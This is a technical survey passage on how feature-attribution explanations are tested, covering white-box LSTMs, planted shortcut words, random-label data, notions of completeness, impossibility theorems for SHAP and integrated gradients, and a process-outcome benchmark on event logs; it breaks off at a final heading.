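A business process has rules about what can follow what, so for event logs one might hope to avoid impossible inputs altogether. The causal method of Yaacov and colleagues attempts this with a simulator of the process, in five steps:

1. Collect the recorded traces and add 100 simulated ones similar to the trace in question. The simulator is an LSTM trained to predict the next event.
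2. Run the model on all of them and select those with a different prediction from the original.
3. For each selected trace, find the shortest opening stretch that settles the new prediction, meaning that no collected trace with the same opening gets another one. List the events of the original trace that differ within that stretch.
4. Discard the list if a smaller part of it is already enough to change the prediction.
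5. Give each event a responsibility of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the length of the shortest remaining list that contains it.

An event that can change the prediction by itself scores 1/2, and one that needs a partner scores 1/3. If a patient has two injuries and either would be fatal, removing one at a time leaves the prediction of death unchanged, so each injury would seem irrelevant. Under this scoring, both receive 1/3, provided that the collected traces include a patient with neither injury.

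Yaacov and colleagues also avoid artificial inputs in their evaluation. They add events to an explanation in order of importance until every trace in the dataset that shares those events gets the same prediction. With a neural network as the model, their explanations were shorter than LIME's on 21 of 22 datasets. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the datasets, and their explanations were shorter than SHAP's on six of the other ten.

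Short explanations are less impressive here than they seem. In one log, 577 traces include 576 different sequences, so a few events may be enough to identify a single trace, which trivially shares its own prediction. Yaacov and colleagues found that their explanations became shorter as the number of activities grew, and suggest that predictions in complex processes depend on more specific patterns. The explanations could also become shorter because fewer traces match.

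Removals can be limited to plausible sequences only approximately, because a network that predicts the next event learns which sequences are likely and may occasionally generate one that the process forbids. The method also considers only the names and order of activities, and Yaacov and colleagues have not yet tested it against explanations known to be correct.

Even a perfect simulator cannot always show which events a model uses. Suppose that in a hospital's records organ failure and cardiac arrest always occur together, in that order, and that the model uses only the arrest. Comparing possible traces cannot reveal this, because each one contains both events or neither. Deleting only the arrest would reveal it, but the resulting trace would be impossible. Restricting comparisons to possible traces makes sense for finding out what would have changed a patient's outcome, but it can hide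 which events affect the model's prediction.

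## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Removal tests are indirect, but researchers can test explanations against a known answer in two ways. They can build a white-box network by setting its weights by hand. They can also train an ordinary network on data containing a planted signal, such as a made-up word that always determines the label, and check whether the explanations highlight it.

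In the second design, planting a signal in the data does not guarantee that the network learns to use it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish a ground truth about the process that generated the data from a ground truth about the model's behaviour. Correctness concerns only the model's behaviour, so a planted-signal test needs separate evidence that the model uses the signal.

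### Networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs for three tasks on strings of symbols.

| Task | Question | Example | Expected explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Are there more a's than b's? | "aaab": yes | Scores of similar size for all symbols, with opposite signs for a and b |
| Subsequence | Does the string contain ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side? | "acb": yes | Nonzero scores for exactly the symbols that belong to such a pair |
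| Brackets | Which closing bracket must come next? | `[([]` needs `)` | The largest score for the last unclosed bracket |

Two of the networks use memory cells as counters. In the counting network, a single cell rises by a fixed amount for each a and falls by the same amount for each b. The subsequence network has seven counters. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier symbol. After "aaabbc", the first four are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the other three are 2, 1 and 0. The network outputs "yes" if any of the last three is above zero.

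The other two networks simulate automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. One solves the subsequence task again, storing only the automaton's current state and the latest symbol and overwriting both at every step. The other, the bracket network, keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one when a closing bracket arrives. All four networks solve their tasks perfectly.

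Hao applied five attribution methods to them: occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. Occlusion replaced a symbol with zeros, and integrated gradients used an all-zero baseline.

#### The input "aacb"

The string "aacb" contains the pair "ab" twice, because either a can pair with the b. The c is in neither pair, so the expected explanation credits only the two a's and the b. The two subsequence networks produce the same output for every string, but their explanations differ.

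| Method | Symbols credited, counter network | Symbols credited, automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | b | Second a, c, b |
| Plain gradient | Unrelated to the pairs, generally higher near the end | b |
| Gradient times input | b | b |
| Integrated gradients | Both a's, b | No clear pattern |
| LRP | b | b |

On the counter network, occlusion gives each *a* a score of zero because the other *a* still forms a pair with the *b*. LRP also misses the *a*'s, because they only open a gate that lets the *b* count, and this version of LRP gives gates no relevance.

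On the automaton network, a symbol made of zeros erases the stored state, and the network continues as if the string began at the next symbol. Occlusion therefore measures whether the symbols after the occluded one would get a different answer on their own. After the first a, the rest is "acb", which still contains a pair, so the first a gets zero. The rest is "cb" after the second a and "b" after the c. Neither contains a pair, so occlusion credits both the second a and the c, although the c is irrelevant.

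Some of these results are wrong only by Hao's standard, because even complete knowledge of a network does not settle how to credit redundant inputs. If the goal is to find which symbols take part in a pair, both a's deserve credit. If the goal is to find the single symbol the answer depends on, only the b deserves credit, and occlusion gives the right result on the counter network.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, deal with redundancy by allowing several right answers. They train networks on data whose labels follow logical rules such as AND and OR, and find every smallest set of inputs that determines the label. They also include inputs that cannot affect the label, and require only that these never score higher than an input from such a set. Every method they examined failed in some scenarios.

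#### Results for all four networks

Only gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched Hao's expectations, and only on the counting task. Occlusion came close on that task, giving scores with the right signs but unequal sizes. The plain gradient gave zero for every symbol because Hao summed the gradient's entries for each symbol, and in this network the entries for a and b are equal and opposite. Taking the length of the gradient vector would have given a nonzero score, so the zeros are partly due to how the entries were combined.

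LRP gave scores of zero to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, which returns the counter to zero. Hao suspected a numerical problem and loosened the gates so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. With gates loose enough to lower accuracy to 90.1%, only 0.2% of test strings had opening stretches scored zero. The share was 22.0% with gates just tight enough for 100% accuracy, and 99.8% with the tightest gates.

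On the bracket task, all three gradient-based methods gave every position a score of zero, because the network's functions are almost flat around real inputs. LRP highlighted the right bracket whenever there was one, though it often gave smaller scores to other unclosed brackets. Occlusion only sometimes found the right bracket.

Hao also ran a removal test on the two subsequence networks, using 100 random strings that contained a pair. The test deletes the highest-scoring symbol, recomputes the scores and repeats until no pair remains. Every string of these four letters is a valid input, so deletion avoids the out-of-distribution problem it creates in ordinary text. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

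| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients is nearly perfect on the counter network and nearly random on the automaton network, although the task and the answers are the same. Hao points out that people explaining a trained network do not know what kind of computation it performs, so they cannot tell which result applies. Occlusion has the best score on the automaton network, even though it credits the irrelevant c in "aacb".

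#### Three nearly identical networks

In the counter-based subsequence network, each symbol adds $\tanh(u)$ to a counter, where $u$ is an adjustable setting. The networks with $u = 8$, 16 and 64 classify every string identically, and their counter steps are all almost exactly 1, differing by less than 0.001. Integrated gradients still gave clearly different scores for "accb" in each network.

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. Hao does not count the differing explanations as a violation, because the three functions are not exactly equal, but concludes that the idea behind the requirement fails in practice.

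The cause is probably numerical error. Integrated gradients scales the input up gradually from zero. In this network, $u$ changes how quickly the symbols' signals rise as the input grows, but not the sequence of values they pass through. The exact integral does not depend on that speed, so the exact scores should be almost the same for all three networks. However, a computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. At $u = 64$, nearly the whole rise happens in the first 3% of the path, where a coarse approximation can miss it. If this explanation is right, the definition of integrated gradients is sound, but the scores a user computes may be inaccurate.

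### Planting words in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant artificial words in ordinary text. They use three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One special word determines the label.
- **Token in context.** The special word determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Two special words determine the label by the order in which they appear.

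They insert these words into copies of real texts, relabel the copies to fit the shortcut, and add them to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger. Before scoring any explanation, they run two checks on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. A model trained on the mixed data should classify nearly all of these texts correctly, and a model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, and models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time.

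The explanation's score is its precision, the share of its top-ranked words that are planted words, counting one top word for the single-token shortcut and two for the others. These are the results for film-review sentences:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (vector length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
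| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

(Integrated gradients here uses the "unknown word" token as its baseline for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 variants of each text.)

The length of the gradient is almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half the planted words when there are two. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. All four methods do well on the LSTM's single-token shortcut, so testing only that case would have missed most of the differences. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length reduces precision on BERT from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.44. This fits Hao's result that adding up the entries erased the gradient's scores.

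The accuracy checks are good evidence that the model relies on the planted words, but they do not quite prove that each of those words matters more than every other word in the text. Bastings and colleagues also tested shortcuts that reversed a text's original label, so that the rest of the text supported the opposite label, and got very similar results. All their figures come from a single training run per model.

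#### Signals of varying strength

Real shortcuts are rarely so decisive. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and measured how strongly GPT-2 relied on them. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, a "bad" actor's name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and a "good" actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. When 1% contained them, the model misclassified every review in which the actor and the sentiment conflicted.

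Eshuijs and colleagues test whether the planted name gets a higher score than a random name inserted into the same review. This is easier to justify than assuming the planted name should rank first when the model also uses the other words. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' own method, which traces the contributions of particular attention heads (components that move information between words), did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. They designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, and they acknowledge that it may not work for other shortcuts.

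In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model to follow complete decision rules. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, to answer yes or no from a description with ten fields, such as colour and horsepower in a car-buying task. Each copy learned a different decision tree using one to four of the fields, and the researchers kept only copies that followed their tree in more than 95% of validation cases.

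A second language model then tried to work out the rule from ten examples, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. Its answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that were named. For models trained to give only answers, F1 was 61.6% with the examples alone, 73.6% with gradients added and 78.4% with relevance patching, a method related to LRP. Four other tools that use the model's internals scored between 60.2% and 63.2%.

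Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores directly, so that the comparison did not depend on the second model's skill. In the car-buying task, whether a field belonged to the rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after accounting for which field it was and its value. It explained an additional 19.0% for gradients and at most 2.3% for the other tools. Gradients therefore also contained information about the decision, while the remaining tools' scores mostly did not.

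Some tests use a known rule of language instead of a planted one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses subject-verb agreement, and a parser marks the right answer automatically. The paper reports that explanation quality differs between model families. But a model can sometimes choose the right verb form from other clues, so a low score might reflect a difference in the models rather than a worse explanation.

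### Planted features in time series

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* scores the same explanations both by removal and against a known answer, then compares the results. Each artificial series is 150 points of random noise with one feature (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) added at a random place. In four datasets the feature is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long (60 points compared with 30). ResNet and InceptionTime neural networks learned to tell the classes apart, nearly always with more than 90% accuracy.

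The study explains 300 test series per dataset with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. The ground-truth score measures how well the attributions pick out the points inside the feature. It starts from the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) and adjusts for the share of points $p$ that belong to the feature, because a longer feature is easier to hit by chance:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - p}{1 - p}$$

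Random attributions score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. The removal test is the degradation score, which replaces as many points as the feature contains.

The ground-truth score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Occlusion on ResNet shows the reversal clearly in the dataset with strong and weak sine waves:

| Score | Class 0 (weak wave) | Class 1 (strong wave) |
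|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Degradation, zeros as filler | 0.561 | 0.231 |

Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so an explanation that did well on one score often did badly on the other.

The two networks differ greatly when their results are averaged separately. The reversal appears mostly on ResNet, while on InceptionTime both scores favour class 1 in five of the eight datasets. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what each network has learned and is not a fixed property of removal tests.

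The ground-truth score may also be at fault. A 30-point wave differs from a 60-point one in the stretch where the long wave continues and the short one has stopped. In the short-wave class, that stretch lies outside the marked feature, so the score penalises an explanation for highlighting it. The study itself acknowledges that a network may need only part of a feature, such as the point where a level shift begins, while the score requires the explanation to cover all of it. High accuracy shows that the network uses the feature somehow, but not which points it uses. The study also lists narrower limits, including its single-variable series, localised features, two network types and three general-purpose attribution methods.

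Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides this design as a software package, so researchers don't have to rebuild it for each study. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) extends planted signals to forecasting, where a model predicts the next 24 points from the past 96. Its data include a repeating daily-style cycle, and under its answer key a faithful explanation must leave that cycle out. This suits the paper's own model, which represents the cycle separately. Another forecaster might infer the cycle from recent points, and a correct explanation of that forecaster would have to include it.

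Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this difficulty by deriving the right answer from the trained model. They build series from separate components, remove one component at a time without creating artefacts, and use the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. The answer is therefore guaranteed to concern the model, but redundant components are assigned no importance, as with occlusion.

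### Data with no signal

Another way to expose errors is to use data with no pattern to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated random 20-token sequences, such as strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on three such datasets, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models performed at about chance. The researchers then recorded which token each attribution method ranked first.

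A method with no bias toward particular positions or kinds of token would spread its top-ranked tokens evenly over both. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token type: BERT | Token type: ModernBERT |
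|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The plain gradient has the strongest preferences overall. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, for instance, it strongly favours the first position. Preferences for position are generally stronger in explanations of BERT, and preferences for particular tokens are stronger in explanations of ModernBERT. The method that differs most from the others also tends to be furthest from an even spread.

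Comprehensiveness and sufficiency revealed none of this. On the dataset of distinct punctuation marks, both were close to zero for every method. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot detect such preferences in a model that has not learned its task. In a sense the scores were right, because no single token had much effect on the output.

Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences mainly to the explanation methods, but their evidence does not fully support this. With random labels, a token's position carries no information about the label, but a network can still respond more strongly to its first token than to its tenth. A correct explanation would then assign more importance to the first token. Since the methods give different results for the same network, they cannot all be measuring the same influence, but the experiment does not show which of them is wrong.

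A follow-up used real sentences and models that had learned almost perfectly to recognise statements about causes. The positive texts combined three such statements in all six possible orders. If a model relied on the same statement regardless of its position, the top-ranked word would fall in each position equally often. Departures from this even split were mostly small. For positive texts on ModernBERT, the distance was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for SHAP, while explanations of BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence. The researchers caution against generalising beyond these six methods and datasets.

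### From small known models to large trained ones

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in a simple setting help predict failures in harder ones. Their inputs have labelled fields and their rules are sharp, so a tool that cannot find the relevant fields there is unlikely to do better on an ordinary model, where the relevant features may be spread out or implicit. This is reasonable as long as the artificial setting is easier in every respect that matters. Hao's networks are simple to describe, but their gates are almost completely open or shut, and some of their functions are nearly flat around real inputs. Both properties make gradient-based explanation harder, and a trained network may not have them.

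Planting a behaviour in a trained model can also make the model's internal activity unusual. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily interpretability tools can find a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method used to plant it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted behaviour shows it reliably and keeps its general abilities. Its comparison of earlier projects found that they consistently reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but hardly ever whether the model's internal activity still looked natural. Without that check, a tool might succeed by detecting traces of the fine-tuning that an ordinary model would not have.

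Good results carry over to some extent between similar models. Gradients could be used to find planted words in BERT and relevant fields in the much larger Gemma. Both are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. On the LSTM, the same gradient method did poorly with two-word shortcuts. Because BERT and Gemma were both using explicit pieces of the input, their results provide little evidence about how well gradients explain predictions that depend on tone or a chain of reasoning.

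*Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs into the weights of transformers, so the workings of the resulting networks are known. Tests of attribution methods on such networks seem to be rare. These tests would use the same type of network as current language models, but the networks would be smaller and not shaped by training.

The protocol of Bastings and colleagues is more directly useful to a developer choosing an attribution method, because anyone who can train the model can repeat the protocol with the same architecture and data. The developer still has to assume that the model handles its own shortcuts much as it handles the planted ones.

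## Completeness: how much of the model's behaviour is covered?

On Hao's counter network, occlusion correctly credited the b in "aacb" but left out the two a's that pair with it, so its explanation was incomplete. Researchers use "completeness" for several properties, and an explanation can have one without the others.

### Four properties with similar names

Nauta and colleagues distinguish reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, from output-completeness, which is how well the explanation accounts for the model's output. A printout of every weight and operation would be fully reasoning-complete. Researchers check output-completeness with removal tests like those described earlier.

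In integrated gradients, "completeness" is a narrow, additive axiom that requires the attribution scores to sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its output for a baseline. Comprehensiveness, despite its similar name, is just one removal score, which measures how much the predicted probability falls when the top-ranked elements are removed.

An explanation can have one of these properties without another. Suppose a model outputs 1 (the insurance claim will be late) if the trace contains "request documents" or "reopen claim", and 0 otherwise. The trace being explained contains both events, along with others the model ignores, such as "send receipt".

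| Explanation | Describes the reasoning | Prediction survives if only the highlighted events are kept | Scores add up to 1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule itself, with both events highlighted | Yes | Yes | No scores | 1 |
| "Request documents" highlighted | No | Yes | No scores | 0 |
| The whole trace highlighted | No | Yes | No scores | 1 |
| "Send receipt" scored 1 and highlighted, all else 0 | No | No | Yes | 0 |

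The second row is like highlighting only "awful" in a review that also contains "dreadful". If the model instead required both events, removing one would lower the output by 1, but keeping only that one would not preserve the prediction. The last row satisfies the additive axiom even though it gives all the credit to an event the model ignores, because the axiom restricts only the total.

### Surrogates that match the output

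Researchers usually judge a surrogate model by its fidelity, meaning its agreement with the model it imitates. If $g(x)$ is the surrogate's label for an input and $c(x)$ is the model's, then over $N$ inputs

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[g(x) = c(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the average absolute or squared difference serves the same purpose.

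Some papers instead compare the surrogate's accuracy with the model's. Nauta and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the two misclassify the same cases. If each is right on 90 of 100 claims but they err on different ones, their accuracies are equal, yet they agree on only 80 claims. A set of rules may not apply to every input, so its coverage, the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies, also matters.

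High fidelity is evidence of output-completeness, but it does not show that the surrogate reaches its predictions in the same way as the model. Suppose every late claim in the log has more than ten events and every other claim has fewer. A one-line decision tree, "late if there are more than ten events", would match the model on every recorded trace, even though the model doesn't use the number of events. For a new claim with twelve events but neither of the two events the model relies on, the tree would predict "late" and the model would not.

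Testing more inputs helps with that kind of error but cannot show whether a surrogate correctly describes how the model works. Hao's two subsequence networks give the same output on every possible string, but one uses counters and the other simulates an automaton. A surrogate that described the counters would have perfect fidelity to both networks but would be wrong about how the second one works. Nauta and colleagues therefore object to papers that present fidelity as correctness.

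### Scores that have to add up

The total required by the additive axiom depends on the baseline. When the model gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being late, the scores must sum to 0.4 if the baseline's output is 0.5 and to 0.8 if it is 0.1.

SHAP also requires choosing what replaces the absent elements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes unconditional replacement, which draws values from a reference distribution regardless of what is present, from conditional replacement, which draws them given what is present. The two give the same results when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise. In the earlier hospital example, organ failure and cardiac arrest always occur together, and the model uses only the arrest. Suppose both occur in 10% of records and the model outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest, so its average output is 0.1. With conditional replacement,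 knowing about either event raises the expected output from 0.1 to 1, and each event gets a score of 0.45. The scores add up to the required 0.9, but half the credit goes to an event the model ignores. With unconditional replacement, the arrest gets the full 0.9.

Even with a good choice of replacement, one score per element cannot describe the effect of every removal. In the claims model, $a$ is the score for "request documents" and $b$ is the score for "reopen claim". Removing either event alone does not change the output, so $a$ and $b$ should both be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so $a + b$ should be 1. No pair of scores can meet all three conditions. The table shows how far four candidate pairs are from the observed changes.

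| Scores $(a, b)$ | Error, first event removed | Error, second event removed | Error, both removed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), from occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2), from the Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

All four pairs have the same total error, and no other pair has a lower one. If we square the errors before adding them, the last pair is best, although it breaks the additive axiom. Adopting the axiom means choosing to have no error when everything is removed, even if that causes errors elsewhere.

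*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same limit for larger models. It adds up the errors over all possible subsets of the input and proves that one score per feature cannot bring the total to zero for simple polynomials such as $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$. It also calculates that the smallest achievable total grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of subsets grows exponentially too, so the average error per subset need not grow. For a model that multiplies $d$ yes/no inputs together, giving each input a score of $2/d$ makes this average shrink as $d$ grows, because most subsets contain about half the inputs.

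You et al. attribute the problem to correlated features, but the scores in these examples fail because the inputs interact, meaning that one input's effect depends on another. They propose scoring groups of features. In the claims model, each event can have a score of 1 and the pair a score of −1 that counts only when both are present. The total is then 1 with both events, 1 with either and 0 with neither, which matches the model's output exactly. They prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ such groups. However, the explanation is longer, and someone has to find the right groups.

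### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attribution scores can tell a user how the output would respond to changes in a feature near its present value. They might want to know, for instance, whether the predicted risk of default would rise or fall with a slightly larger loan. The main theorem has four premises:

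1. The attribution method is complete in the additive sense. Its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, each using one feature, every feature gets the score its own function would give it.
3. The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
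4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two. The conclusion concerns any rule for choosing between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the scores alone:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

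Here specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second when it is present, each for the least favourable model in the class. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

A complete method can give an input the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one input, the baseline is 0 and the input being explained is 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 halfway, then falls to 1. A complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. But a small increase in the input from 2 raises the first output and lowers the second.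 Linearity extends this example to models with many features.

The scores in this example correctly compare the input with the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as a description of what happens near the input. People do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

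The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the scores do reveal its behaviour. For small enough changes, the gradient, which is not complete in this sense, can be used to distinguish sensitive features from insensitive ones perfectly. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also works, though it can take a lot of computation. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. This procedure gives no false positives and misses fewer than one case in ten, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

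The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in average cases and in trained networks too. For one family of simple curves, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

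None of these datasets consisted of sequences. The theorem fits sequences of values that can change slightly, such as sensor readings or loan amounts, better than it fits text, where a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features only if they have more than a few values. The either-or example gives the more relevant limit when asking whether a prediction would stay the same without a certain word.

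SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, and the theorem limits what users can infer from their results. Later accounts sometimes describe the theorem too broadly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a result of the broader kind. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a collinear pair. A faithful ranking must then put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A tie would avoid the conflict, but "complete" is used here in yet another sense, meaning that the ranking decides every pair.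 The result does not rule out a correct ranking for a single trained model.

### Which attributes an explanation covers

Explanations of event-log models can also leave out whole kinds of information. Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, divide the inputs into three types. Control-flow attributes record which activities occurred. Event attributes, such as the officer on duty, can change from one event to the next, while case attributes, such as the amount requested, stay fixed. The benchmark covers seven classifiers on thirteen event logs, which come from four public sources, and uses four metrics:

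- **Parsimony** is the number of attributes with a nonzero weight in the explanation, counted separately for each type.
- **Functional complexity** is the percentage of predicted labels that change when every attribute of one type gets a different value, chosen at random from those in the log.
- **Importance ranking correlation** compares the explanation's ranking with permutation importance, the increase in the model's error when one attribute's values are replaced at random. A value of 1 means identical rankings.
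- **Level of disagreement** compares how many attributes of each type are in the top ten of those two rankings. If one top ten has 1 control-flow, 2 case and 7 event attributes and the other has 2, 2 and 6, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$.

The last metric only measures the balance between attribute types, so two top-ten lists could share no attributes and still have a disagreement of zero.

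The table shows the results for a log of building-permit applications. The label depends on whether a specific activity follows another, so a good model has to use control-flow attributes. AUC measures predictive performance, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The explanations are SHAP values for XGBoost and the random forest (both combine many decision trees), attention weights for the two neural networks, and the model's own coefficients or rules for each of the others. A logit leaf model sorts cases with a decision tree and fits a logistic regression to each group.

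| Model | AUC | Attributes used: control-flow / case / event | Labels changed (%): control-flow / case / event | Ranking correlation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 93.42 | 12 / 3 / 0 | 95.84 / 1.46 / 0 | 0.47 | 2.83 |
| Logit leaf model | 93.67 | 149.5 / 24.5 / 49.5 | 98.75 / 4.37 / 0.8 | 0.37 | 3.74 |
| Generalized linear rule model | 89.21 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 94.81 / 26.68 / 0 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
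| XGBoost | 87.96 | 50 / 21 / 64 | 91.78 / 5.7 / 18.27 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Random forest | 92.16 | 222 / 34 / 86 | 90.32 / 2.13 / 6.34 | 0.34 | 4.24 |
| LSTM | 90.29 | 1 / 1 / 11 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional network | 90.66 | 1 / 1 / 11 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.03 | −0.07 | 3.61 |

The neural networks use fewer attributes partly because they take the ordered sequence of activities as one attribute. The other models receive 266 control-flow attributes that count how often each activity occurred in the trace.

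Across all thirteen logs, logistic regression had the best average AUC, and the two neural networks averaged 81.23, compared with 86.08 for the other models. Opaque models therefore had no general advantage in performance. The rule model had the lowest average AUC but the highest ranking correlation, while logistic regression had the second-lowest correlation. Stevens and De Smedt infer a trade-off between performance and faithfulness.

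Logistic regression's position is a reason to doubt this. The model computes its output directly from its coefficients, so they cannot misrepresent how it makes predictions. A coefficient measures the effect of one more unit of an attribute, whereas permutation importance also depends on how much the attribute varies. The two can therefore correlate weakly even when the explanation is perfectly correct.

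The near-zero percentages for the neural networks are also hard to interpret. Stevens and De Smedt conclude that these networks' attributes have almost no influence on the predictions, even though the attention weights indicate that they are important. But the test replaces one type at a time. If two types carry the same information, replacing either may not change the prediction, as in the claims example. The test also counts only label changes, so it misses changes in probability that don't cross the threshold.

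The percentages above 90 have a different problem, because the models may be reacting to an impossible input. Every count has to change, so every activity that did not occur gets a count above zero. The longest trace in this log has 101 events, so at least 165 of the 266 activities are missing from any case. The altered case seems to contain all of these missing activities, which outnumber the events in any real trace.

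The benchmark gives a reason for caution about using attention as an explanation. XGBoost with SHAP had a higher ranking correlation than the LSTM with attention on 9 of the 13 logs, and the random forest with SHAP had a higher one on 10, even though attention weights are part of the LSTM's computation. However, these comparisons change both the model and the explanation method, so the difference may not be due to attention.

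### A process model that outputs its own explanations

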